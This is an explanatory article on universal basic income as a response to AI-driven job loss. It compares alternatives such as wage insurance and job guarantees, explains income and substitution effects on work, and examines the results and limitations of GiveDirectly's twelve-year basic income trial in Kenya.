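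Job losses may come too suddenly for a government to wait for proof, which is a better argument for supporters than a forecast of their own. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession. While business is good, a company may keep copywriters it could replace with AI, then dismiss them all when sales fall. Congress would then have to design a new payment system as tax receipts fell and claims piled up.

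This is a stronger argument for preparing to make payments than for starting them now. For a tiny fraction of $3.24 trillion, a government could build a register of residents, make sure it can send each of them money, and pass a law that triggers payments under set conditions, as Bores suggests. It could do this without settling whether Bourne or Ford is right about the 2030s. Starting payments now would need a different justification, such as the insecurity people already feel.

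### What cash does not replace

Besides money, a job gives many people colleagues, a reason to get up and an answer when strangers ask what they do. Wildberger had this in mind when he talked about people stuck at home with endless videos. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, rejects UBI in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* and wants the country to change how it trains and values workers instead. She has raised $500 million for a fund to do so. In slides that the Bank of England has posted, the economist Korinek lists the distribution of "meaning & agency" as a separate concern from income and asks whether work should be mandatory.

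Acemoglu makes a more political objection, comparing UBI to the "bread and circuses" with which Roman and Byzantine rulers kept people quiet. He thinks people need economic opportunities and a say in how their country is run.

The best reply is that a UBI would not cause the job loss. If Tom's agency replaces him with software, he loses his colleagues and his professional pride whether or not he receives a UBI, and being poor as well would not help him. The payment might also let him coach a football team or look after his father, and some people find as much purpose in these activities as in writing advertisements. Pensioners live without wages, and few people think this deprives them of dignity.

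Still, pensioners have usually worked for decades, and their friends have retired too. A 28-year-old man who has never been hired is in a different position, and money alone won't give him a career to look back on. The reply shows that a UBI is better than no income, but not that a government with $3.24 trillion to spend should put all of it into cash if some of it could create jobs that people would value.

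### A payment that a government can cut

Anyone who lives on a UBI depends on the next parliament to keep funding it. Trammell and Ho trace the fear of losing bargaining power to the view that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because factories needed literate workers, who lived close together in cities and could organise.

Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Wealthy people pay taxes today partly because other taxpayers fund courts that punish anyone who doesn't, and a similar arrangement could keep transfers going when most people no longer work. American budgets offer some support for this. Social Security, the public pension, still costs the government more than interest on its debt, even though interest reached a record $1.36 trillion this year. Retired people can't strike, but they vote, and a UBI would have even more recipients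 than Social Security.

A government could weaken a payment without abolishing it, though. If it froze a UBI at $1,000 a month and prices rose by 3% a year, after ten years the payment would buy only about what $744 bought at the start. Congress could reduce that risk by linking the amount to prices or to GDP, but a later Congress could undo the link. Interest payments rose by 12% this year, and a government short of money looks for savings in its largest programmes.

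### Ownership stays where it is

A UBI gives people money but does not change who owns companies. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that long spells without work would reduce families' wealth as well as their income, because they would use up savings, draw on their pensions early and put off buying a home. A monthly cheque that covers only rent and food would not reverse this, and the gap between households that own shares and those that don't would keep growing.

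A tax on profits already works a bit like part-ownership. If the government takes 25% of a company's profits and shares the money out equally, citizens get roughly what they would get from owning a quarter of the company. But the tax gives them no votes and no claim on a company that moves abroad. Altman's proposal for public ownership tries to give them both. People who worry mainly about poverty can do without these rights, but anyone worried about a few owners dominating the country would probably insist on them.

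### Other remedies

Most critics of UBI still want governments to help workers. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind essay, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies separately on welfare, people's control over their lives, feasibility and how well they would hold up in different futures. A policy can do well on one criterion and badly on another. The four main alternatives to a UBI differ most in whom they would reach.

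| Remedy | Who is covered | How soon it could help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | People who lose a job and take a worse-paid one | As soon as they start the new job | Promising results from existing programmes |
| Stronger unemployment benefits | People with enough recent employment | Within weeks, if the claims systems cope | Decades of use, mostly in ordinary recessions |
| Job guarantee | Anyone able and willing to work | Slowly, because someone has to organise the jobs | Large programmes in the 1930s, few modern tests |
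| Public wealth fund | Every citizen | Decades, unless it receives a very large gift of shares | Working funds in Alaska and Norway, none large enough to replace wages |

Wage insurance is the cheapest of these for each person it helps. Suppose Tom loses his job as a copywriter, which paid $2,000 a month, and finds one in a café for $1,200. An insurer that covers half the difference pays him $400 a month, usually for a limited time. The payment gives him a reason to take the café job quickly, and a year later he has a recent employer to put on his CV. But the scheme pays nothing until he finds work, so it fails in the future that Amodei fears. It also doesn't help graduates who have no previous wage to insure.

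AI Frontiers describes the evidence for wage insurance as promising, but its example, Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, is a different scheme, in which employers cut hours instead of staff and the state replaces part of the lost pay. It helped Germany avoid a rise in unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis, when many of the workers it covered were waiting for orders to return. If a client now uses software to write its advertisements instead of ordering them, those orders may never return, and the scheme would only delay layoffs.

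Stronger unemployment benefits would cost far less than a UBI. The US labour force has roughly 170 million people, so 4% unemployment means about 6.8 million. Paying each of them $24,000 a year, twice the UBI in the earlier example, would cost about $163 billion, or 5% of the UBI's gross cost. At 10% unemployment, the cost would be about $408 billion. This difference in cost is the most convincing argument against a UBI as a response to layoffs, though it is less convincing for the freelancers and first-time jobseekers whom unemployment insurance misses. Equitable Growth, a research group in Washington, urges policymakers to take such limits into account before a large disruption, and says recent cuts have already left workers with fewer options. Robert Litan has estimated the cost of another variant, which *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* presents as a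 way to protect workers displaced by AI.

Health insurance complicates all of these schemes in the United States. Edwards (2026), an economist, calls it the main obstacle to long-term support for the unemployed. Many Americans get insurance through their employer, and when they lose the job they can often keep the policy only by paying the employer's share as well as their own. A family that did so could easily spend a whole $1,000 UBI on premiums. A cheaper way to get insurance might help more than extra cash would.

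Edwards also suggests letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits. The government could expand AmeriCorps, the national service programme, or hire more people for work such as the census. A job guarantee answers the objection about purpose better than cash does, provided that the work really needs people. If software could do their jobs, workers would soon notice that they weren't needed. Korinek's slides list work that people might keep doing anyway, such as jobs that depend on trust or personal connection, and overseeing AI. Care for elderly people would probably qualify, though it wouldn't suit every displaced worker.

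A government would also need time to find that work, train people and hire managers. The United States employed millions of people on public works in the 1930s, when private employers were not hiring, so public employment is possible on a large scale. But those workers were not chosen by lottery, so it is hard to know how they would have fared without the programme.

The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centre-left think tank, gives priority to training and calls skills the most powerful defence against disruption. Corinth, from the right, also favours training, along with apprenticeships and rewards for working. But Solon and Gramm, writing for the conservative Hudson Institute, argue that earlier government efforts to help people move between jobs did little for those workers and raised costs for everyone else. Their argument is a fair warning against treating training as the obvious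 alternative to cash. Choosing a course may be especially hard when AI could become able to do the new job before the student has learned it.

A public wealth fund would cover everyone, including people who have never worked, and could pay them without an annual vote on taxes. Alaska's fund, which grew from oil revenue, sends residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, while Norway's helps pay for public services. But paying someone $1,000 a month would require $300,000 in the fund, so covering every American adult would take about $81 trillion, or two and a half times annual US output. A country could start building a fund now, but people who lose their jobs before it is large enough would need help from another programme.

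## How an unconditional payment could change the amount people work

Unlike wage insurance or a job guarantee, a UBI pays people whether or not they work, so many economists expect people to work less. Someone with an extra $1,000 a month can cut her hours, take longer between jobs or stop working altogether. If millions of people do this, the country produces less and the government collects less tax. The government then has to raise the tax rate, as in the four-person example, which gives people another reason to work less.

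In *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, Hoynes and Rothstein (2019) expect any UBI to reduce work, at least at first. For decades, US governments have tried to avoid this by giving cash mainly to people who can't easily work, or through the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low pay and gives nothing to people without earnings. A UBI would instead pay almost every adult, whether or not they work.

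Hoynes and Rothstein add that less work is not necessarily a failure. If machines have taken many jobs, a government may want some people to give up badly paid work. But they doubt that voters would keep paying large sums to people who choose not to work.

### More money and a lower reward for work

Suppose Maya, the nurse, earns her $3,000 a month by working 150 hours at $20 an hour. A donor starts sending her $1,000 a month, and her taxes stay the same. She could now work 100 hours and still have $3,000. She probably won't cut her hours that much, because she would like some extra money as well as extra time, but she may well drop a shift. This is the income effect, the change in work that comes from having more money at an unchanged wage.

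If the government pays the $1,000 instead and finances it with a 25% tax on earnings, Maya pays $750 in tax and is only $250 better off, so the income effect is much smaller. But she now keeps $15 instead of $20 for each hour of work, so an hour off costs her less. The substitution effect is the change in work that comes from keeping more or less of each extra dollar earned, and here it also gives her a reason to work less.

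Someone earning $4,000 a month would pay as much in tax as she received from the payment, so only the substitution effect would remain. A surgeon earning $10,000 a month would lose $1,500 overall, which is a reason to work more, but she would also keep less of her pay for each hour, which is a reason to work less. Nobody can tell from theory alone which effect would be larger.

People often confuse the income effect with the substitution effect. In *Confusing Income Effects and Substitution Effects*, the economist David Friedman gives the example of a critic who warns that a negative income tax will make poor people less willing to work, and a defender who replies that they will still want things they can't afford. The reply addresses the income effect but not the substitution effect, which can lead people who want more money to turn down an extra shift because they would keep very little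 of the pay.

Hoynes and Rothstein report estimates of both effects from American trials of a negative income tax in the 1970s. People worked roughly 1% less when their income rose by 10%, and roughly 1% to 2% less when their take-home pay per hour fell by 10%. If Maya responded in the same way, she would work about five fewer hours a month with the donor's money, and between five and nine fewer with the tax-funded UBI.

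Even these estimates are hard to apply to a permanent UBI, because the trials lasted only a few years. If Maya knows that her $1,000 a month will stop after three years, she may treat it as $36,000 to spread over the thirty years she still expects to work. That is only $100 a month, so the income effect would probably be smaller than under a lifelong payment. The substitution effect may be larger in a short trial. The 1970s schemes reduced the payment as people earned more, so for a few years people lost less income than usual by taking time off, and they may have taken more of it as a result.

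Suppose Maya does work five hours less. The hospital loses $100 of work, but the loss to everyone else is smaller. At a 25% tax rate, she gives up $75 of take-home pay for time that is worth about that much to her, and the government loses the other $25 in tax. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief by the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, uses this reasoning to argue that lost tax revenue is the main cost of a fall in work. The argument is convincing for small changes that people choose freely, but it leaves out the patients who wait longer because the hospital can't fill the shift.

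### The tax on taking a job

The same reasoning can also predict more work, because many existing benefits punish people for taking a job. Economists measure this with the participation tax rate, the share of gross pay lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits when a person takes a job:

participation tax rate = (taxes paid + benefits lost) / gross pay

Suppose an unemployed woman receives a benefit of €560 a month and finds a job that pays €2,000 a month. She pays €400 in tax and loses her benefit, which together equal (400 + 560) / 2,000 = 48% of her pay. If she keeps the €560, as she would with a UBI, she loses only the tax, which is 400 / 2,000 = 20% of her pay. The job then makes her €1,600 a month better off instead of €1,040.

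People can lose a much larger share of their pay when several benefits shrink at once. In Finland, unemployment benefit fell by 50 cents for each euro earned above €300 a month, and housing benefit fell by another 34 cents. The Finnish trial let unemployed people keep €560 a month after they found work. In *Removing Welfare Traps*, Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021) calculated how much the people eligible for the trial would lose by taking a job paying €2,000 a month. The average loss was 65.5% of pay under the ordinary rules and 42.5% with the basic income. For people who also received housing benefit and social assistance, the basic income cut the loss from 81.4% to 61.4%, so the job would have raised their monthly income by €772 instead of €372.

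Gilroy, Heimann and Schopf (2014), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found that a basic income in Germany could draw more people into work because they would keep more of their earnings than they do under means-tested benefits. Their standard model assumes that people work only for the money, so the result doesn't depend on anyone enjoying their job. The gain would probably be smaller in the United States, where the Earned Income Tax Credit already rewards people for taking low-paid jobs. Hoynes and Rothstein note that the combined rate of tax and benefit withdrawal there is negative for people with very low earnings.

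The government also has to pay for the UBI. If it adds a 25% tax on pay, the woman with the €2,000 job pays another €500, and her participation tax rate goes back up to 900 / 2,000 = 45%. She still has slightly more reason to take the job than she had under the old benefit, but she has much less reason to accept overtime, because she keeps 55 cents of each extra euro instead of 80. Verho and colleagues point out that their own trial improved the reward for work more than any realistic national scheme could, because nobody's taxes rose to fund it.

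### Holding out for a better job

Most people have to wait for a job offer and then decide whether to accept it, whereas these calculations treat work as something people can buy or sell by the hour. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), who designed the German trial, model the decision to accept a job offer in *Basic income and labor supply*.

In the model, an unemployed person receives job offers at random, and she would be more productive in some jobs than in others. She and the employer bargain over how to divide what the job would produce. Part becomes her wage, part pays for pleasant conditions such as a short commute, and the employer keeps the rest. If they can't agree, she keeps searching and lives on the basic income, so she refuses any job she likes less than continuing to search.

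An extra €100 usually matters more to someone with very little money, so an unconditional payment helps an unemployed person more than it would once she had a wage. This makes waiting for a better job relatively more attractive. If €100 were worth the same to everyone, the payment would not change her decision, because she gets it whether or not she accepts a job. With the payment, she refuses more offers and stays unemployed for longer, but the job she finally takes suits her better. Employers also have to offer her a better deal because she can afford to say no.

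The payment can also change which job someone chooses. Suppose Tom has lost his copywriting job and has two offers, one from a call centre that pays $1,900 a month for night shifts and one from a theatre that pays $1,400. Without the payment he needs the extra $500, so he takes the call centre job. With $1,000 a month coming in, he may choose the theatre. He is employed either way, and he may be happier at the theatre, but he earns less there and pays less tax.

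Some people who prefer a job guarantee worry that employers will pay less once the state covers part of their workers' living costs. In the model, this can happen if the payment is large. Extra money then does little for people without jobs, while workers can still benefit by accepting lower pay for more pleasant work. This makes having a job relatively more attractive, so people accept offers they would once have refused, and employers can keep part of the gain. If workers and employers have equal bargaining power, the employer's share of each additional euro of the payment approaches half.

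In the examples that Bernhard and colleagues work through, employers start to gain only when the payment is so large that people would pay to work. A few people might pay to act in a play, but hardly anyone would pay to stack shelves. A newer supplement by the same researchers covers three sets of preferences. In one case, the payment has no effect on how choosy people are about jobs, and in another it makes them choosier. In the third, a small payment makes them choosier and a large one makes them less choosy.

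Kasy, who also worked on the German trial, and Lehner think a UBI is unlikely to push wages down. They argue that to do so, it would have to weaken workers' alternatives or lead them to offer more work. Wages could still fall if people with a basic income cared less about small differences in pay and became less likely to leave a low-paying employer. Kasy and Lehner are more worried about benefits that depend on having a job, because a worker who quits loses the benefit along with the wage.

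The model takes the number of job offers as given. That is reasonable for a trial with 107 recipients in a country of more than 80 million people, but not for a national UBI. If many people worked less, employers might have to raise wages to fill vacancies, and the higher wages would lead some of them to work more again.

### When cash pays for a sewing machine

In a poor country, the same payment may help people work more. Suppose a woman in a village could earn an extra $25 a month if she had a sewing machine, which costs $300. The machine would pay for itself in a year, but no bank will lend her the money. If she can save $5 a month, she needs five years, and a child's illness could use up her savings before then. If she also saved a payment of $20 a month, she could buy the machine in one year. Each hour of her work would then bring in more than before, so she may work longer hours even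 though she is richer. The Kenyan trial tests whether people invest in this way, and whether a lump sum helps them more than monthly payments.

Baird, McKenzie and Özler reviewed evidence from low- and middle-income countries in *The Effects of Cash Transfers on Adult Labor Market Outcomes*. They found that general cash transfers usually made little or no difference to how much adults worked, though elderly people and some refugees worked less. Money meant for starting a business or finding a job tended to raise work and earnings, probably because people could afford the cost and take the risk.

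*Does Poverty Change Labor Supply?*, by Karlan, Banerjee and colleagues, describes an experiment in northern Ghana that gave some people grants and offered paid work making bags. The people who received grants worked more, whereas the simple income effect would have led them to work less. The grant programme had several parts, so cash alone may not explain the result.

People in rich countries also run short of money for useful investments, even though they can usually borrow more easily. Hoynes and Rothstein expect a UBI to help some students stay in education and some mid-career workers retrain, and people with more skills tend to work more later. But Daruich and Fernández's model predicts less education, largely because it includes the taxes that fund the payment. Recipients in a donor-funded trial could therefore train more even if the model is right about a national scheme.

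### What a trial would have to measure

The employment rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. If some people quit because they have more money and an equal number take jobs because work now pays better, the rate stays the same. A good trial therefore has to measure more than the employment rate.

| Measure | What it helps to test | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Whether people stop working, or start because they can keep the payment | The two changes can cancel out |
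| Hours | Whether people with jobs work less | People may not remember their hours accurately |
| Job changes, including pay and conditions | Whether people move to better or pleasanter jobs | A lower wage may reflect a nicer job or a worse deal |
| Search effort | Whether unemployed people look less hard or hold out for better offers | People who like their current job also send fewer applications |
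| Self-employment | Whether people use the money to start a business | Some people work for themselves only because they can't find a job |
| Tax revenue | How much any fall in work costs everyone else | Revenue may drop while people retrain and recover later |

Bernhard and colleagues tracked employment and wages through German social security records, which avoids relying on what recipients choose to report. The records don't include working hours or the self-employed, so the researchers also surveyed participants every six months.

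## The twelve-year basic income trial in Kenya

A trial in rural Kenya has measured hours, self-employment, pay and business activity together, where people had reasons to work more as well as less. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, began the payments in 2018. In 44 villages it gives every adult about $22.50 a month and has promised to do so for twelve years. Rich and poor villagers get the same amount, without conditions, so the scheme is a UBI within those villages. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) described the results after about two years in *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya*.

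### Four groups of villages

The villages are in Siaya and Bomet, two of Kenya's poorer counties. Before the payments began, 85% of households said they had gone hungry at least once in the previous year. Nearly three-quarters farmed, and about a fifth ran another kind of business. Only 13% had a bank account but 86% had a phone, so GiveDirectly sends the money through M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, and recipients withdraw cash from a local agent.

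The researchers picked 295 small villages at random and then divided them into four groups by lot.

| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult | What people could expect after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 100 | None | Nothing |
| Long-term arm | 44 | $22.50 a month | Ten more years of payments |
| Short-term arm | 80 | $22.50 a month for two years | Nothing |
| Lump-sum arm | 71 | $500, in two halves two months apart | Nothing |

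Two years of monthly payments add up to $540. The lump sum is a little smaller because money is worth more when it arrives early, so the researchers discounted the later payments at 8% a year. About 23,000 adults in 195 villages received money, each in their own name. People who moved to a village after GiveDirectly enrolled its residents get nothing.

Paying whole villages lets researchers see economy-wide effects, meaning changes in wages, prices, taxes and business activity that appear only when many people are paid. It also makes the results less precise, because neighbours share the same rain and market, so 5,000 people in 44 villages provide much less information than 5,000 people scattered across Kenya would.

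Interviewers visited about 30 households in each village before the payments started and returned between October 2019 and January 2020. They reached 97% of the households and also traced adults who had moved away, which matters in a study of work because people who leave to look for a job are easy to lose track of. By the second visit, the three paid groups had received roughly the same amount of money, so any difference between them should come from how they were paid and what further payments they expected.

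### Hours of work

Households in the control villages worked a total of 2,752 hours a year, or about 20 hours a week for each adult. Households in the long-term arm worked 62 hours more. The standard error was 68 hours, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 71 hours to a rise of 195, or about −3% to +7%. Even the largest fall in that range is only about half an hour a week for each adult.

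The promise of twelve years of payments did not make people stop working, at least in the first two years, but a small reduction in work is still possible. The trial's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of its size would probably detect, is about 7% of working hours. The payments were worth about 11% of what control households spent. If Kenyan villagers responded as Americans did in the negative income tax trials of the 1970s, extra income on that scale would reduce their work by about 1%, or 30 hours a year, which is too little to detect in these data. The trial also couldn't isolate the income effect, because recipients' neighbours had more money to spend too, and that created work.

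The kind of work people did changed more than the amount. Households in the long-term arm did about 100 fewer hours of wage work, a fall of 10%, all of it in farm jobs. They spent about 96 more hours running their own non-farm businesses, a rise of 18%, though the confidence interval just includes zero. They also spent about 66 more hours on their own farms, but that estimate is too imprecise to mean much. A researcher with only payroll data would have concluded that the payments cut work by 10%.

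The Kenyan result is in line with evidence from other poor countries. A meta-analysis of 115 studies, covering 72 unconditional transfer programmes in low- and middle-income countries, found that the payments increased work on average (Knight, 2026, *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash*). However, most of those programmes probably paid only some of the people in a place, and for much less than twelve years.

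### More shops, higher wages

The table compares each paid group with the control group. Banerjee and colleagues adjusted money amounts for Kenya's low prices. A daily payment of $0.75 buys about as much there as $1.88 would in the United States. A dagger marks results whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Measure | Control group | Long-term arm | Short-term arm | Lump-sum arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
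| Hours worked per household, per year | 2,752 | +2% | +4% | +3% |
| Businesses per village, including farms | 73 | +14%† | +5% | +20%† |
| Business revenue per village, per month | $150,207 | +41%† | +15% | +72%† |
| Net revenue per village, per month | $54,534 | +52%† | +27% | +65%† |
| Household income without the payments, per year | $2,518 | +20% | +27% | +51%† |
| Household consumption, per year | $7,867 | +5% | +8%† | +7% |
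| People at risk of depression | 47% | −8 points† | −7 points† | −4 points† |

Most of the growth in the long-term villages came from outside farming. Net revenue from non-farm businesses nearly doubled, and about 70% of the new businesses were in retail. In *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (Aizenman, 2023), Tavneet Suri, one of the researchers, said she had expected people to buy fertiliser and water pumps, as they had in earlier studies. But a shop is more likely to succeed when every adult in the village has an extra $22.50 to spend each month.

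The 52% rise in net revenue may overstate how much better off households were. Net revenue is sales minus costs, and the researchers did not count the family's own labour as a cost. If a woman stops weeding a neighbour's maize for wages and opens a kiosk, everything she earns there counts as new net revenue, but she is better off only by the difference between those earnings and her old wages. Household income, which includes both wages and business earnings, rose by 20%, with an interval from a small fall to a rise of more than 40%. The village estimate of net revenue is also imprecise, with an interval from about 7% to 96%.

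Newcomers contributed some of the growth. The number of households rose by 13% in the lump-sum villages and by perhaps 7% in the long-term ones, though the latter increase could be due to chance. New residents didn't receive payments, but they shopped, and some may have opened businesses. A family that moves its shop from one village to another doesn't add to the national economy.

In the villages where people commonly hire outside labour, about 60% of the total, elders also reported that farm wages were 19% higher and construction wages 40% higher in the long-term arm than in the control group. Most of the increase probably came from employers wanting more workers rather than from recipients becoming choosier, because the pay respondents said they would accept for a public works job was only about 3% higher. The amount of wage employment in the villages did not fall, so people from elsewhere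 seem to have taken the jobs that recipients left.

This helped labourers and hurt the farmers who hired them, and a trial that paid scattered individuals would have missed it. It also complicates the argument about whether cash makes people lazy. Recipients did less work for other people, as critics predict, but they did so because they had better uses for their time.

Land values also rose by roughly 15% to 20%, based on owners' estimates of what their plots would sell for, since hardly any land changed hands. Part of the increase reflects repairs to buildings, and part may be the effect people worry about with rents, where cash payments push up prices. Most of these villagers own land and so gain when its price rises, but tenants in a city would not.

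### Food and depression

Households in the long-term group spent about 10% more on food than control households, and bought more protein and a wider variety of food. Their spending on everything else hardly changed. Total consumption rose by only 5%, which could be due to chance. The rise was small partly because households put some of the money into livestock, tools and shops.

Critics of cash transfers sometimes predict that recipients will spend the money on alcohol. Banerjee and colleagues asked respondents about their own drinking and, since people may hide that, about their neighbours' drinking too. Respondents' reports of their own drinking did not change. Respondents in control villages estimated that about nine people drank daily, on average, and the estimate in the long-term villages was about two lower.

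Depression fell in all three arms. Interviewers used a standard questionnaire that scores symptoms from 0 to 60, with 16 or more indicating risk. In the control group 47% reached that score, compared with about 39% in the long-term arm. The lump sum had only half as large an effect, though it raised incomes the most. The researchers suggest that people who have put everything into a business worry about losing it, while people with ten years of payments ahead have something to fall back on. Another possible explanation is that monthly recipients had been paid within the past few weeks, while lump-sum recipients had received nothing for well over a year.

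People in the long-term arm scored slightly lower on questions about how much control they had over their lives. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that a basic income makes people freer, but the difference is only marginally significant and may be noise.

### Why one large payment did as well as a twelve-year promise

GiveDirectly had given each group about the same amount when the interviewers returned, yet villages with lump sums or a twelve-year promise had grown more than villages with two years of payments. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model of a household that, like the woman who needed a sewing machine, wants to make one big purchase and can't borrow the money. A household's wealth changes from month to month like this:

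next month's wealth = R × (wealth now + income − spending)

For an ordinary household, R is below 1 because cash savings are eroded by inflation, theft and loans to relatives, so a dollar saved is worth less than a dollar next month. Some households could raise R above 1 by starting a business, such as a shop, but they must first pay a one-off cost. Households choose how much to spend each month to live as well as possible over the whole period, and they prefer steady spending to going hungry one year and eating well the next.

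In the researchers' simulation, a household begins with $1,432 and earns $210 a month, or $341 with the monthly payments. A shop costs $2,900. A household in the lump-sum arm receives about $3,000, so it can buy the shop at once and have money left. A household with monthly payments is $1,468 short and would need a little over eleven months to buy the shop, if it saved every payment and lost none of the money.

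A short-term family in the simulation gets payments for only twelve months. To buy the shop, it would have to go without for nearly all of that time, and it would then have little left to stock it. It does better to eat well and buy a few things for the house. A long-term family faces the same wait but then has years of payments to invest, so the sacrifice is worth making. When the researchers cut the cost of the shop to $1,450, families in all three arms could buy it immediately. Doubling the payments also led all three to invest. In the model, how long the payments are promised for matters only when the purchase is large compared with the payment.

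Some of the evidence fits the model, which predicts that people accumulate household goods when they can't put their money to better use. Short-term households accumulated more of these goods than long-term ones. Long-term households also paid about 70% more into savings clubs than control households, compared with 16% more in the lump-sum arm and 8% more in the short-term arm. These clubs are popular in Kenya and turn small payments into a lump sum. In one that Aizenman described, members each put in $10 a month, and a different member takes home the $100 pot each time. Suri thinks people trusted the clubs more when they knew that every member had ten more years of income.

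However, the savings-club figures are weaker evidence than they look. They come from a late-2022 phone survey that asked about the previous three years. For most of that time, only the long-term arm was still receiving payments, so its members may have saved more because they had more money. The response rate was also about nine percentage points higher in the long-term arm than in the control group, where it was 83%.

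Other explanations would produce the same pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that their model isn't the only possible one. A woman in a long-term village might open a shop because she expects her neighbours to have money until 2030, or because a failed shop wouldn't leave her hungry. She might also borrow against her future payments, but the researchers found no increase in borrowing in the long-term arm.

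The ranking of the three arms is also uncertain. The lump sum clearly beat the short-term payments on the number of businesses and their revenue, but its differences from the long-term payments on both measures could easily be due to chance. The advantage of long-term over short-term payments is borderline. Banerjee and colleagues, who knew before they started that the trial was too small to compare the arms reliably, call these comparisons "just suggestive". GiveDirectly's *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* makes the stronger claim that the long-term group improved more than the short-term group "on nearly every measure", but the short-term group had larger increases in consumption and household income.

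Over twelve years, a long-term recipient will get $3,240, about six times as much as other recipients. If a government mainly wants people to start businesses, and the businesses last, it could give each adult $500 instead and help six times as many people for the same money. Long-term payments are better for giving people an income they can count on when a harvest fails or a shop closes, because $500 received in 2018 is not much use to them in 2026.

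### Prices, and a separate study in Siaya

Revenue can rise because shops sell more or because they charge more. Interviewers recorded prices in 104 markets near the villages, but many markets served both paid and unpaid villages, which made it hard to compare prices between the two groups. The central estimate is a price rise of about 10%, with an interval from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 35%. This is too imprecise to show whether prices rose overall, though Suri told Aizenman that inflation did not seem to have gone up. Some estimates for single arms, including farm prices in the long-term arm, show significant increases.

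Much better evidence on prices comes from another GiveDirectly programme, which people often confuse with this one. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2019) studied one-off payments of about $1,000, rather than a monthly income, to poor households in a different part of Siaya between 2014 and 2017. Only families with thatched roofs qualified, about a third of the total.

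The study covered 653 villages. Researchers randomly assigned groups of villages to be high-cash or low-cash areas, then randomly chose two-thirds of the villages in high-cash areas and one-third in low-cash areas to receive payments. They recorded prices every month and compared places by how much cash was circulating nearby. At their peak, the payments exceeded 15% of local GDP. Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even in the months with the most money.

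Households that received no money also benefited. Eighteen months after the programme started, they were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, mostly because they earned more in wages. The published version, *General equilibrium effects of cash transfers*, estimates that each dollar from GiveDirectly raised local output by about $2.50. Recipients worked about as much as before.

The villages could absorb so much money without higher prices because many businesses had spare capacity. The average non-farm business saw 1.7 customers an hour. A miller who spends most of the day waiting for customers can serve twice as many without buying another mill or raising her prices. That is the kind of slack Ford had in mind, and a busier economy would have less of it.

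The extra activity may have lasted. In *Long-Run Enterprise Responses to Redistribution*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2023) estimated that, five to seven years after the payments, non-farm businesses in areas with more cash had 25% higher revenue and 18% higher profits. Neither figure was statistically significant, and the analysis was preliminary. GiveDirectly reported in *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (June 2026) that recipients were still spending about 12% more up to seven years later. The charity expected ten-year results within a year.

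### Doubts about the evidence

People reported their own hours for the previous twelve months, which few could recall accurately. Recipients may also want to look hard-working to an interviewer they associate with the money. A household that exaggerated by one hour a week would account for 52 hours of the 62-hour annual increase. Two reviewers assessed the paper for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research (Tagat 2024, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). One of them raised self-reporting as a weakness, according to the organisers' summary in a comment on GiveDirectly's post. The researchers' census of 9,850 businesses and wage data from village elders partly answer this criticism. They support the finding that villagers moved into self-employment, but don't establish that total hours stayed the same.

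Two of the five authors, Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and serve as unpaid directors, as the paper discloses on its first page. The charity describes the research as "fully independent from GiveDirectly's operations". That is a narrower claim than independence from the charity, which has an obvious interest in favourable findings about cash transfers. According to AEA RCT Registry's *Universal Basic Income in Kenya* (2018), the researchers registered the trial in April 2018, more than a year before the follow-up survey, which made it harder to pick favourable results. One reader who compared the plan with the paper could not find several of the planned outcomes, including people's aspirations and a crime index. Work and income were in both, so the gap doesn't affect the main finding.

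GiveDirectly's own summary deserves more suspicion than the paper does. Under a heading about monthly UBI, it quotes the researchers as saying that the effects on household income were "positive and significant", but their full sentence limits this to the lump-sum and short-term arms. The effect on income was not significant in the long-term arm, the only one with a twelve-year income.

Recipients probably spent some of their money outside the paid villages. The trial would understate the benefits of the payments if this spending helped shops in control villages, and overstate them if new shops in paid villages took customers from control villages. Banerjee and colleagues tested for effects on neighbouring villages and mostly found none, but they warn that the test was weak because they had about half as many villages as the Siaya study, spread more thinly. Egger and colleagues found that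 business revenue depended largely on how much money went to the surrounding area. They warn that studies like this one, which randomly assign villages and assume that payments in one don't affect another, may give misleading results in densely populated places.

The hardest objection to answer is that the money came from outside the villages. GiveDirectly raised the payments from donors, and the Gates Foundation and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation helped to fund the research. The payments brought in an extra 11% of spending. If Kenya's government taxed its own citizens to pay for a UBI, spending would rise in some places and fall in others.

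A national scheme paying each adult $270 a year would cost about $128 per resident, if adults made up the same share of the population as in these villages. By GiveDirectly's figures, the government budgeted $93 per person in 2022/23 for health, education, water and social protection together. Banerjee and colleagues hope that some recipients would eventually earn enough to pay into the system, but the 20% rise in long-term household income is too uncertain to base a budget on.

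### Two years of a twelve-year promise

All the main results date from the end of 2019, when people in the long-term arm had been receiving payments for less than two years. The researchers think that in the early years twelve years may "feel like forever". That would make this a good test of how people respond to a permanent income, provided that they believed a foreign charity would keep paying them. People who thought the payments might stop would have had good reason to keep working.

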